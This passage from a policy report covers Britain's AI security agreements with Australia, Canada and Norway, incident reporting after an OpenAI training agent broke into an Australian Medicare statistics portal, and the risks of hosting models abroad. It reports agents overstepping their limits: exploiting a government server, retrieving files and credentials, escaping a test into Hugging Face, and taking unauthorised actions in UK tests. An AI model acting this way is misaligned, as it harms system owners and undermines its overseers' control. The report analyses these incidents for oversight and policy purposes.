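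Narayan signed the Norwegian statement in Oslo on 12 November with Torgeir Micaelsen, the minister for digitalisation and public governance. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* involves more organisations than the other two texts. It pairs UK AISI with AI Norway, a government body for AI; Britain's NCSC with NSM, Norway's National Security Authority; and Taskforce RAID, a British military unit, with Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI.

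| | Australia, 25 May | Canada, 13 October | Norway, 12 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Aim to share it on new capabilities and risks | Will improve sharing, including through Five Eyes channels | Explore exchanging knowledge of capabilities and risks |
| Evaluation methods | Aim to share good practice and do joint research | Will set up regular exchanges; exploring coordinated evaluations | Explore sharing good practice, including on cyber security |
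| Staff exchanges | "Open the door" to them | "Exploring" them | Not mentioned |
| Standards | Good practice in testing only | Will work on interoperable security standards | Explore closer cooperation on international standards |
| Defence | Not mentioned | No specific project | Explore joint development, testing and use of military AI |

Descriptions of the agreement between Britain and Australia differ considerably in how firm a commitment they imply. The Australian overview says the two countries "aim to" cooperate, though this is one government's summary and the signed wording may be firmer or weaker. The British press release says the institutes "will work together", but only that the agreement will "open the door" to staff exchanges. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* later described the deal as "providing for staff exchanges".

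The Canadian text is the most firmly worded of the three. The governments "will" take action on standards, enhance information-sharing and expand technical cooperation. But they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would take up the most staff time. The promise to "enhance" information-sharing is also easy to keep, since one extra meeting a year would be enough.

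In the Norwegian statement, the ministers "committed to explore collaboration in the following potential areas", which they could do without agreeing to collaborate in any of them. The statement adds that it creates no rights or obligations and that any cooperation depends on available resources. But it names the offices that should talk to each other and the two ministries that will coordinate the work. An NSM official who wants to exchange findings on AI testing with the NCSC can now cite a minister's signature when asking for time and a travel budget.

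### Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting

The most useful commitment in the Canadian text is to share information "through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes intelligence and cyber agencies already have secure networks, matching classification levels and decades of practice in exchanging secrets. The AI institutes are civilian bodies outside that system. For example, the industry ministry runs Canada's institute, with research help from the National Research Council and a charity, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

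Suppose UK AISI discovers that a widely available model can break into a control system used in dams in both Britain and Canada. Publishing the finding would help attackers, so UK AISI could instead give its report to the NCSC. The NCSC could then send it to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which could warn the dams' operators. Britain and Canada would not have to negotiate a new information-security agreement first.

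Intelligence agencies could also send reports to the testers, which might be even more useful. If Canadian intelligence learned that an adversary had planted text in a certain language, or had targeted a certain make of equipment, UK AISI could search for a backdoor among far fewer possible triggers.

Several things could still hold up a report. The governments have not said who decides which channels are "appropriate", or how many people at either institute have the necessary clearances. A developer's contract may forbid UK AISI to pass on what it learned during a test. Most of the tested models come from the United States, one of the three other Five Eyes countries, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the US government would see a British report to Canada about an American model. After the disputes of 2026, Britain and Canada might sometimes want to settle that before Britain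 sends one.

Australia belongs to the Five Eyes too, so its cyber agency can use the same channels, although the overview of its MoU does not mention them. Norway is not a member, and its statement leaves existing international agreements unchanged, so Britain and Norway would have to share classified information about AI under their existing arrangements, either directly or through NATO. The statement's link between the NCSC and NSM covers good practice in security and testing, with no mention of intelligence reports or warnings about live attacks.

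### Standards that both countries accept

Britain and Canada also plan to develop "interoperable" standards for AI security. Standards are interoperable if evidence a supplier gathers for one also counts towards the other, even when their wording differs. The governments want this to lead to "recognition", which would presumably let a supplier that had passed an assessment in Canada use the result in Britain.

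Suppose, using invented numbers, that the British standard has 40 requirements and the Canadian one has 35, of which 30 are equivalent. Recognition would reduce the number of checks for a supplier selling to both governments from 75 to 45. A small security company might then enter a market it would otherwise have skipped.

Mutual recognition of certificates could do more for security than the joint Five Eyes guidance, which nobody checks suppliers against, because a ministry could reject any supplier without a certificate. But each country would then depend on the other's assessors. If a Canadian assessor failed to notice that an agent could rewrite its own logs, a British ministry that accepted the certificate would miss the flaw too. Suppliers would also have a reason to seek out the most lenient assessor, so the two countries would need to agree on how to test a requirement as well as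 on its wording.

Britain's AI security agreements with Australia, Canada and Norway are at an early stage. The countries have promised to collaborate on standards and to identify "priority areas for future cooperation" on common international standards. They can start from Britain's code of practice and the European baseline requirements, both of which the Five Eyes agencies recommend as further reading. The pace is a worry because a standard that takes three years to write may not cover attacks developed in that time.

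### Taskforce RAID and the Norwegian defence centre

The Norwegian statement is the only one of the three with a definite military element. RAID stands for Rapid AI Delivery. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the taskforce in June 2026 to get AI tools to the armed forces faster. It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and has £100 million from the Defence Investment Plan, according to the UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. It is working first on four problems:

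- processing and analysing intelligence to support commanders' decisions
- combining information from many sources, including the electromagnetic spectrum
- military planning
- autonomous and uncrewed systems

To save time, the taskforce has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The government did not list the exemptions, but it promised strict assurance processes and a new group of outside advisers. Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, said he was determined that RAID would not be "just another piece of window dressing". A week after the launch, Coulter reported in the technology publication Sifted that some founders and investors expected the Ministry of Defence's slow procurement to hinder the taskforce.

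The taskforce's job is to adopt AI, and securing it is at most part of that. Its link with Norway matters for AI security because the two countries want to identify opportunities to develop, test and adopt military AI together, and a tool that both forces use can fail in both at once. For example, a prompt injection hidden in a captured document could mislead both British and Norwegian analysts.

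Joint testing could reduce that risk, because a Norwegian team that had not built the tool and was under no pressure to deliver it would be more likely to notice a skipped check. The team would need to know which controls RAID had waived. The ministers did not describe the Norwegian centre's powers or say whether it would have a right to see British test results, so it is too early to tell whether the link will work this way.

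The statement complements the Lunna House Agreement of December 2025, under which Britain and Norway will run a joint fleet of Type 26 anti-submarine frigates. RUSI notes that the agreement also covers shared maintenance and uncrewed systems. Crews who share ships and a maintenance base would soon notice if one navy's software behaved differently from the other's. UK AISI is one of RAID's related organisations, so the taskforce has a route to testers who specialise in attacking models.

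### How working together builds trust

Before a government acts on a test result, even one from an ally, its officials usually want to know how the testers got it and whether they would get it again.

In the agent-hijacking study of January 2025, attacks succeeded far more often when testers repeated them. If the British institute had tried each attack once and the Canadian institute 25 times, a minister comparing their results might have wrongly concluded that one of them had done poor work. To avoid this, institutes running a coordinated evaluation would agree beforehand on the version of the model, the tools it may use, the number of attempts and what counts as a success. Each would then run the tests separately, and they would investigate any difference too large to be chance.

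In July 2026, Canada's institute published advice on what evaluators should report so that readers can understand and trust their results.

Agreed methods also let institutes combine their evidence, which matters most for rare failures. Suppose a team attacks an agent 1,000 times and never succeeds. The agent may still be vulnerable, because an attack that works once in 5,000 attempts would probably not have shown up. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the highest success rate *r* that fits the result satisfies

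(1 − *r*)^1000 = 0.05

which gives about 0.3 per cent. If a second institute also fails in 1,000 independent attempts, the limit falls to about 0.15 per cent. For a ministry whose agent receives 10,000 such attacks, this cuts the plausible worst case from about 30 successes to 15. But the institutes can add their attempts together only if they tested the same version in the same way.

The teams should run a common set of tests to compare results, and each should also design its own tests so that they don't all miss the same faults.

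Staff exchanges teach testers what written methods leave out. A Canadian tester who spent six months at UK AISI, for example, would learn how her colleagues score an answer that is only half useful to an attacker, which results they privately distrust, and how often a startling finding turns out to be caused by a faulty test. If the UK sent a warning two years later, she could tell her minister how seriously to take it, and she would know whom to call with questions. But exchanges are slow and depend on individuals, who may leave for better-paid jobs at a developer. A new institute like Australia's would also find it hard to spare even one experienced person. And a visitor could see a company's unreleased models only if the company agreed, which might exclude her from the most interesting work.

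### What the earlier partnership with Canada produced

The first Canadian partnership, which ministers announced in May 2024, is the best guide to whether the new promises will be kept. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence* was in some respects more definite than its successor. The countries said they "will put measures in place" for professional exchanges and secondments. UK AISI would share its priority access to Britain's public AI computing facility with the Canadian institute so that the two could do joint research, and the governments would work towards a memorandum of understanding.

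Two and a half years later, the ministers were "exploring" staff exchanges. The 2026 text does not mention shared computing or a memorandum, and it reports no secondments. Some exchanges may have taken place without publicity, but the ministers would probably have announced a successful scheme. The delay is partly because Canada did not create its institute until November 2024, six months after promising its cooperation.

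Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in Parliament, records a $1 million agreement with UK AISI in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, the agreement resulted in four Canadian projects, each receiving $165,000 for one year ($660,000 in total), with a possible second year.

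Two of the projects relate fairly directly to security. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is adapting the statistics of rare events to estimate how often a model will fail when failures, including jailbreaks, are too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together. The other two projects concern corrective training for models already in use and simulated physics data for studying how models learn.

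The projects belong to the Alignment Project, a British-led fund that had reached £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, Australia's institute joined the funders at that point, before it had an MoU with Britain. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, several times Canada's share. The fund is concrete cooperation, with named researchers and budgets, but a country could evidently join it without a bilateral agreement on AI security.

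The institutes have also tested models together. Singapore and Britain led an exercise in several languages, and Canada contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Such cooperation is useful because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language its developer hardly tested, and each country can supply speakers the others lack. Canada also helped to publish joint test results at the Paris summit in February 2025. But these exercises belonged to the ten-member international network of AI institutes, and the Canadian briefing does not attribute them to the partnership with Britain.

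Britain's partners also have agreements with each other. Australia and Canada signed the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) in March 2026. Canada had once planned a similar document with Britain. Canadian and Norwegian ministers met in February and issued the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026). With so many overlapping arrangements, small institutes could spend a lot of their time in meetings to coordinate their work. The international network could reduce that time by running one test for everybody.

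### Duties, money and models

None of the published texts requires an institute to tell its partner about a dangerous flaw. A simple rule could require each institute to warn the other within 48 hours of confirming a serious flaw. If a developer's contract or a security rule prevented the warning, the institute would have to tell its partner that it was withholding something. A partner could notice a breach of such a rule, whereas nobody could show that a government had failed to "enhance" its information-sharing.

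The texts also set no budget and no dates for a first joint test or exchange. The UK is providing RAID's £100 million for its own forces, and the Norwegian statement does not reserve any of it for joint work.

The largest omission from the agreements is access to models. Britain can test American models only while their developers agree, and no agreement with Australia, Canada or Norway can change that. The partners start from a weaker position than Britain, which has a larger institute and a longer record with the developers. They may therefore learn about new American models mainly from UK AISI, which can share only what its contracts allow. If Britain lost its access again, the partners would lose much of this information. Canada has its own developer, Cohere, which has signed an MoU with the Canadian institute, but the partnership with Britain makes no use of it.

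Developers signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, three days before the Norwegian statement. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including Britain, Canada, Norway and Japan but not Australia, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public store of non-sensitive results in a standard format, and better early warning of serious incidents. The developers also agree to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so the declaration gives no right of access to testers who lacked it before.

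The declaration is wider than the three bilateral agreements but gives officials less to act on, since it assigns no tasks to particular agencies. The signatories agreed to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had no objection to the text, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work".

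## An American AI agent in an Australian government system

Less than four weeks after Britain and Australia signed their memorandum on AI security, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government website. The agent was looking up a statistic during a training exercise, in a way that nobody had authorised, and had not been sent by a hostile state. OpenAI found out in August 2026 but did not tell Australia until September, and apparently no law or agreement required it to do so sooner.

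### What the agent did

OpenAI gives its models research questions during training so that they learn to find and interpret published information. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI did not plan to release the experimental model, which ran without all the safeguards of its public products.

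In its search for the spending figure, the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, publishes figures on medical spending on this website. Without an account or password, the model found a way to make the server carry out its instructions through the public query page. As part of the same search, it then read internal files and settings and left a small test file on the server.

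OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records. Like the AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's bookings, the model pursued a legitimate goal by a method its user had not approved. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later called the breach "not super sophisticated", which suggests that a moderately skilled attacker could have got in the same way and stayed longer.

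The joint tests that Britain and the United States run on new models would probably not have prevented this. Developers give government testers models they intend to release, and OpenAI did not plan to release this one.

### From intrusion to announcement

All dates below are in eastern Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
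| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

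Nothing was found in the first 54 days because nobody was looking. OpenAI began to review its old training runs only after July, when its models got out of a cyber security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI software. The review covered billions of runs. By October it was costing more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

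OpenAI's delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse. Kwon told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports his explanation that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so looked for a technical contact. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the defence minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during that month, about a week before the company's email. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach then.

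OpenAI sent its warning at 2:42 am to an email address that Services Australia keeps for public tip-offs. The agency has a round-the-clock security operations centre, but staff checked this inbox only once a day and read the email almost 36 hours later. The news then took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the officials who coordinate national cyber security.

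Albanese told reporters that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days that passed before his office heard about it. But Services Australia did not notice the intruder on its own server during those 83 days either, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

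### Who could have warned whom

OpenAI could have phoned the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) or a minister's office on 12 August. It could also have told an American agency such as CISA and left that agency to warn the ASD. It is unclear whether any American agency knew of the breach before Canberra did.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. The American route could be efficient in a case that large, because one US agency could warn several allied governments at once. But Australia would learn only what the US government chose to pass on. After the American export order in June and the reported restrictions on British testing, an ally might reasonably want the company to notify it directly as well.

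Services Australia could also have warned others sooner. A foreign health ministry using similar reporting software might have had the same weakness, and the ASD could have alerted its partners as soon as it had a description of the flaw.

Few of these warnings were compulsory. Kwon described OpenAI's disclosures as "voluntary actions" for which the company had been trying to devise a standard. Australian privacy law requires the agency that holds personal information to tell the regulator and the people affected about serious breaches. That duty probably did not apply here, since nobody has found that the AI agent reached personal information. Services Australia has also been slow to meet this duty when it does apply. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that auditors found it had processed only 27 per cent of confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June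 2025.

Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police, however, said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. They had not examined the case, so their explanation leaves open whether the agent broke the law.

### The British tests of July 2026

A government can also cause an incident of this kind. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests with internet access, during which its agents acted against real people and organisations. In ten of the runs (about 8 per cent), the agents took a total of 19 actions that the testers had not authorised.

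A test server in Britain can reach a company in Canada as easily as one in Leeds. The Canadian company would at first see only an intruder using British government equipment, and its security team might suspect espionage. The mistake is also more awkward for a government to make than for a company, because a state is responsible under international law for the conduct of its own agencies.

Contractors complicate this further. Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, ran exercises that were meant to stay offline, but OpenAI reports that a configuration error gave the models access to the internet. If a British contractor tested an American model on a server in Norway and the model broke into a Canadian system, four countries would be connected to the incident. Unless they had agreed beforehand who should warn the victim, each might assume that another had done so.

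A notification arrangement between allies should therefore cover government testers and their contractors as well as developers. Britain would find it hard to ask American companies for prompt warnings if its own institute did not have to give such warnings.

### What counts as an incident

OpenAI's review found activity on four Australian government websites. By the October hearing, the known total was at least five. The four cases the company described in September show how hard it would be to write a definition.

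| Website | What OpenAI's models did | Was it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics, Services Australia | Ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | Yes |
| Crime statistics, New South Wales | Obtained configuration, logs and other technical data through a public tool that supplied the credentials itself | Arguable, since the site handed the data over |
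| Health reporting, Victoria | Found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics | Unclear, according to OpenAI, because it depends on the agency's access policies |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded data that appears to have been public, and failed to get past access controls | Only if failed attempts count |

A definition limited to successful break-ins would leave out the last case, even though the failed attempt there came shortly before the successful one at Services Australia. Including every attempt could overwhelm the recipients with reports. If a developer reviewed two billion runs and one in a million contained an unauthorised attempt, it would have 2,000 incidents to report. A sensible compromise would require an immediate warning when an agent gets past a security control or changes anything on someone else's system, and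 a periodic summary of failed attempts.

In early September, before the Medicare incident became public, OpenAI acknowledged that developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that the people in charge of a model did not intend. The company said this after Reuters reported on another incident, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

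### Deadlines, contacts and logs

If a rule had required OpenAI to notify Australia within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the warning would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't require a company to look for breaches. It could even discourage companies from looking. Faster discovery would require a separate duty for developers to monitor agents that have internet access.

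OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the June intrusion and paged staff to review it. Kwon told the hearing that the company had warned the New South Wales government of a more recent hack within 48 hours. At that speed, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 21 June. OpenAI has also blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives the models stored copies of web pages instead, which should prevent more harm than any reporting rule.

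A short deadline means the first report will sometimes be wrong. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, or the email may have meant only the credentials of individual users. Either way, a security team needs to know quickly if credentials have been taken, because it can change a stolen password in minutes. An arrangement between allies should therefore require corrections as well as the first warning. Kwon drew a similar lesson in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, saying it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

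The recipient must be ready too. Each country could name one office that answers at any hour, has the authority to wake the responsible minister and knows which agency runs which system. A developer would then not have to work out which of several email addresses to use. In Australia, the ASD would be an obvious choice.

Investigators also need both the developer's logs, which show what the agent was trying to do, and the victim's logs, which show what it reached. If Services Australia had deleted its server records after 60 days (an invented figure), those from 19 June would have disappeared more than three weeks before OpenAI's email arrived. Australia would then have had to rely on the company's account of its own agent. OpenAI offered to supply evidence, but nothing obliged it to keep that evidence or to give investigators the parts that might embarrass it.

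### Why a company would report itself

Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. A new penalty could discourage the next company from reporting a breach, unless the law punishes concealment much more harshly than a breach that is honestly reported.

Take a company that cares only about fines. Let *q* be the chance that somebody else discovers the incident, *R* the fine after a voluntary report and *C* the fine after concealment. The company will report if

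*R* < *q* × *C*

If *q* is 10 per cent, the fine for concealment has to be more than ten times the fine for a reported incident. Companies also worry about their reputation and employees who might talk, so the ratio could be smaller in practice. But *q* may be very low for an agent that leaves few traces. Governments can raise *q* by monitoring their own networks better.

It is probably fairest to protect the act of reporting, so that nobody is worse off for having reported an incident, but to keep companies liable for carelessness before it. A developer that switched off its monitoring and let its agents act freely on the internet should not escape punishment by reporting the incident promptly.

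### Australia's plans

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the published text creates no new duty and sets no start date. However, the headline of a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), presents compulsory reporting as settled.

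Albanese went further than the text, saying that national AI standards due by the end of the year would set out a proper process for notifying the government, and that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. Companies that report in time are expected to get some protection, but the government has not said how long they will have to report. Information Age expects AI safety legislation in 2027.

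The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, it could apply to a developer whose model carried out harmful acts that the developer had not taken reasonable measures to prevent. This would avoid a difficulty in the Medicare case, where no human intended the intrusion. It would also give a company's lawyers a reason to advise against reporting incidents, so the protection for timely reports will have to be clear enough for them to rely on.

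The review's one obvious weakness was that the prime minister's department conducted it with several other bodies, including the ASD and Services Australia, whose own handling of the warning was part of the problem. The government published the recommendations but withheld the findings, so outsiders cannot judge how critically the agencies examined themselves.

An Australian law would bind companies that do business in Australia. OpenAI has good reason to keep doing business there, as it is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, and it has told parliament that it would welcome compulsory reporting. A developer with no Australian customers could ignore the law, and the Australian government would then need help from the developer's own government.

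### What allies have agreed so far

No pair of allies appears to have announced a dedicated arrangement for reporting AI incidents to each other. Britain's agreements with Australia, Canada and Norway do not require a warning, and the Paris Declaration goes no further than a promise to explore sharing incident reports.

There is some support for compulsory reporting in both Britain and the United States. The regulator that a British parliamentary committee proposed in November could receive incident reports if Parliament made reporting compulsory. The National (2026) reported that US Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents after the Hugging Face breach in July. Either duty would help an ally only if the agency receiving the reports also had to share them with that ally.

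The United States has meanwhile announced a channel for AI incidents with China, its main rival. Rivals need a dedicated channel because they have few other ways to communicate and might mistake an accident for an attack, whereas American and Australian cyber officials already speak routinely. A channel only establishes whom to call, however, and the news about Medicare did not pass through any of the many channels that Washington and Canberra had in August 2026.

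Allies already accept a stricter rule for each other's secrets. Japan and the United States, for example, must report suspected leaks to each other immediately. A similar clause for AI could require each government to warn the other as soon as it learns that an agent under its jurisdiction has entered the other's systems. Making sure the government learns of it would be harder, since only a company knew in the Medicare case.

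## Chips and data centres: Pax Silica and the hosting of models abroad

Agreements on testing and incident reports do not cover the hardware that AI models run on. The United States deals with that hardware mainly through Pax Silica, a group of countries it brought together in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy for AI. In November 2026 ten of its members declared that they would protect this supply chain together. One of the ten, the United Arab Emirates, also plans to host a large amount of American computing capacity. A government may therefore soon rely on a model running in a data centre that neither its own authorities nor those of the developer's country control.

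### Ten signatures in San Francisco

The first Pax Silica summit, held in Washington on 12 December 2025, produced a declaration that Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described as non-binding. In the text, published online by the Government of Lithuania, the members promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. On 12 June 2026, the American export order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's two newest models, including those in member states such as Britain and Japan.

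In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan as members after the June 2026 summit. He also lists the usual criticisms of the group: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada's absence is particularly odd from a security point of view, since it belongs to the Five Eyes. The group's documents also have different signatories. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

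Only ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the State Department's announcement and the full text. (The text speaks of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a footnote explains that some signatories mean artificial intelligence by it.)

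The signatories agreed to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport and communications, the energy and computer systems they depend on, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. For this infrastructure, the signatories worry about disruption, hostile control and exposure of the data that passes through it.

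A frontier model's weights easily fit the first definition, although the text mentions neither weights nor data centres. Its examples mostly concern the movement of goods. The text leaves open whether the signatories have agreed to protect a hosted model from its own host, and any answer would have to come from the working groups. The State Department proposed five, on innovation policy; the adoption of AI in key sectors; supply chains; "safe harbors" and security hubs; and AI security and resilience.

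The declaration has no deadlines, inspections or penalties, and it would not oblige a signatory that discovered a theft to tell the others. Even the passage on enforcement refers to cooperation on "our respective policies", so each country keeps its own rules. Anews reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, had told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week. By early December there was no public sign that they had.

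Of the nine countries that signed with the United States, only Australia, Japan, South Korea and Britain have a defence treaty with it. The other five are partners that may share Washington's interests on chips but not on China. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial from Hong Kong, observes that treaty allies also keep their options open. Within days of signing, Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. Talking to Beijing is harmless enough, and the United States has its own AI channel with China, but a member cannot assume from the declaration that another member's data centres exclude Chinese suppliers or customers.

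There is also little public evidence of funding. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund for minerals, factories and chip supply. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system for verifying cargo that would start in Panama, and closed applications eight days later. It cited funding of up to $50 million, but the official listing gave the programme's estimated funding as $0. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the award.

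*Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department released a rule the same day to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from reaching advanced American chips through data centres elsewhere. Unlike the declaration, the rule has legal force. A country that wants to host those chips will probably be affected by the rule sooner than by anything in the declaration, because its data centres will need to know who is behind each rented account.

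### The campus in Abu Dhabi

During President Trump's visit in 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The National. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that a single frontier training run could need 5 gigawatts by 2030, about as much electricity as a city of a million people uses.

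When the campus was announced, the two governments said that G42, an Emirati company, would build it and American companies would help operate it. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said the agreement contained strong guarantees against the diversion of American technology. Such guarantees mainly protect the United States by keeping chips and computing power away from China, and give less protection to a third country whose data passes through the site.

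In a hypothetical case, a British ministry uses an American model on this campus to analyse confidential reports. Someone could copy the developer's weights, read the ministry's reports, or alter the model so that it gives the ministry false answers. Both the developer and the ministry depend on a site in a third country, where the dangers range from people in the building to the local courts.

**Site staff.** A technician who spends a few minutes alone with a server can remove a drive or attach a recording device. American operators could reserve the server halls for their own vetted employees, but electricians, cooling engineers and guards would still need access. The operators would depend on Emirati authorities for many of the background checks. Requiring people to work in pairs helps against one bribed person, but much less if the same intelligence service has recruited both.

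The servers pass through factories, ports and warehouses before they reach Abu Dhabi. The Silicon Highway would verify shipments cryptographically, which could show that nobody had swapped or opened a crate on the way. It would not reveal a component altered at the factory.

Chips can also leave the site after delivery. Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity, followed by chain-of-custody records and random audits. Audits need not be large. If 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips had disappeared, an inspector who checked 300 at random would notice with a probability of

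1 − 0.99^300

or about 95 per cent. If only 100 had disappeared, the inspector would have to check about 3,000 to be equally confident. Finding a chip that somebody has tampered with is much harder, because it sits in the right place with the right number on it.

**Firmware** is the software built into a device that starts before the operating system and controls the hardware. A modern server contains many such programs, for example in its network cards, drives and the small management computer that lets an administrator restart the machine remotely. An attacker who corrupts one of them can keep access to the server even after all the software above it is reinstalled. Operators also have to update firmware regularly, so a later update could compromise a server that was clean on delivery.

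**Network.** Encryption can hide the ministry's reports on their way to Abu Dhabi if only the protected chip can decrypt them. Whoever runs the cables can still see when messages travel and how large they are. An observer would learn something from a sudden rush of requests from a defence ministry at three in the morning, even without being able to read them. The host can also disconnect the site.

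An Emirati court or minister could order local staff to hand over machines, or send police to seize them. The site's American operators are also subject to American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad, and the export order of June 2026 showed that the American government can also stop a service. The British ministry would therefore be exposed to two foreign legal systems, with no say in either.

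A treaty could reduce the legal risk. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that makes the premises inviolable, much like an embassy's. Britain could ask for similar protection in Abu Dhabi, but the site would belong to others and serve many customers, so separating British machines from the rest would be difficult. The host government could also break its promise of inviolability in a serious dispute.

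### What a chip can prove from a distance

Confidential computing is meant to let the developer and the ministry rely less on the people with access to the machine. The processor sets aside a protected area, often called an enclave, that the machine's administrator cannot read, and it encrypts data it writes to ordinary memory. Attestation then lets someone in London check that the enclave is genuine before sending it anything secret. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among their priorities for AI security.

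The details vary between makers, but the usual procedure runs as follows:

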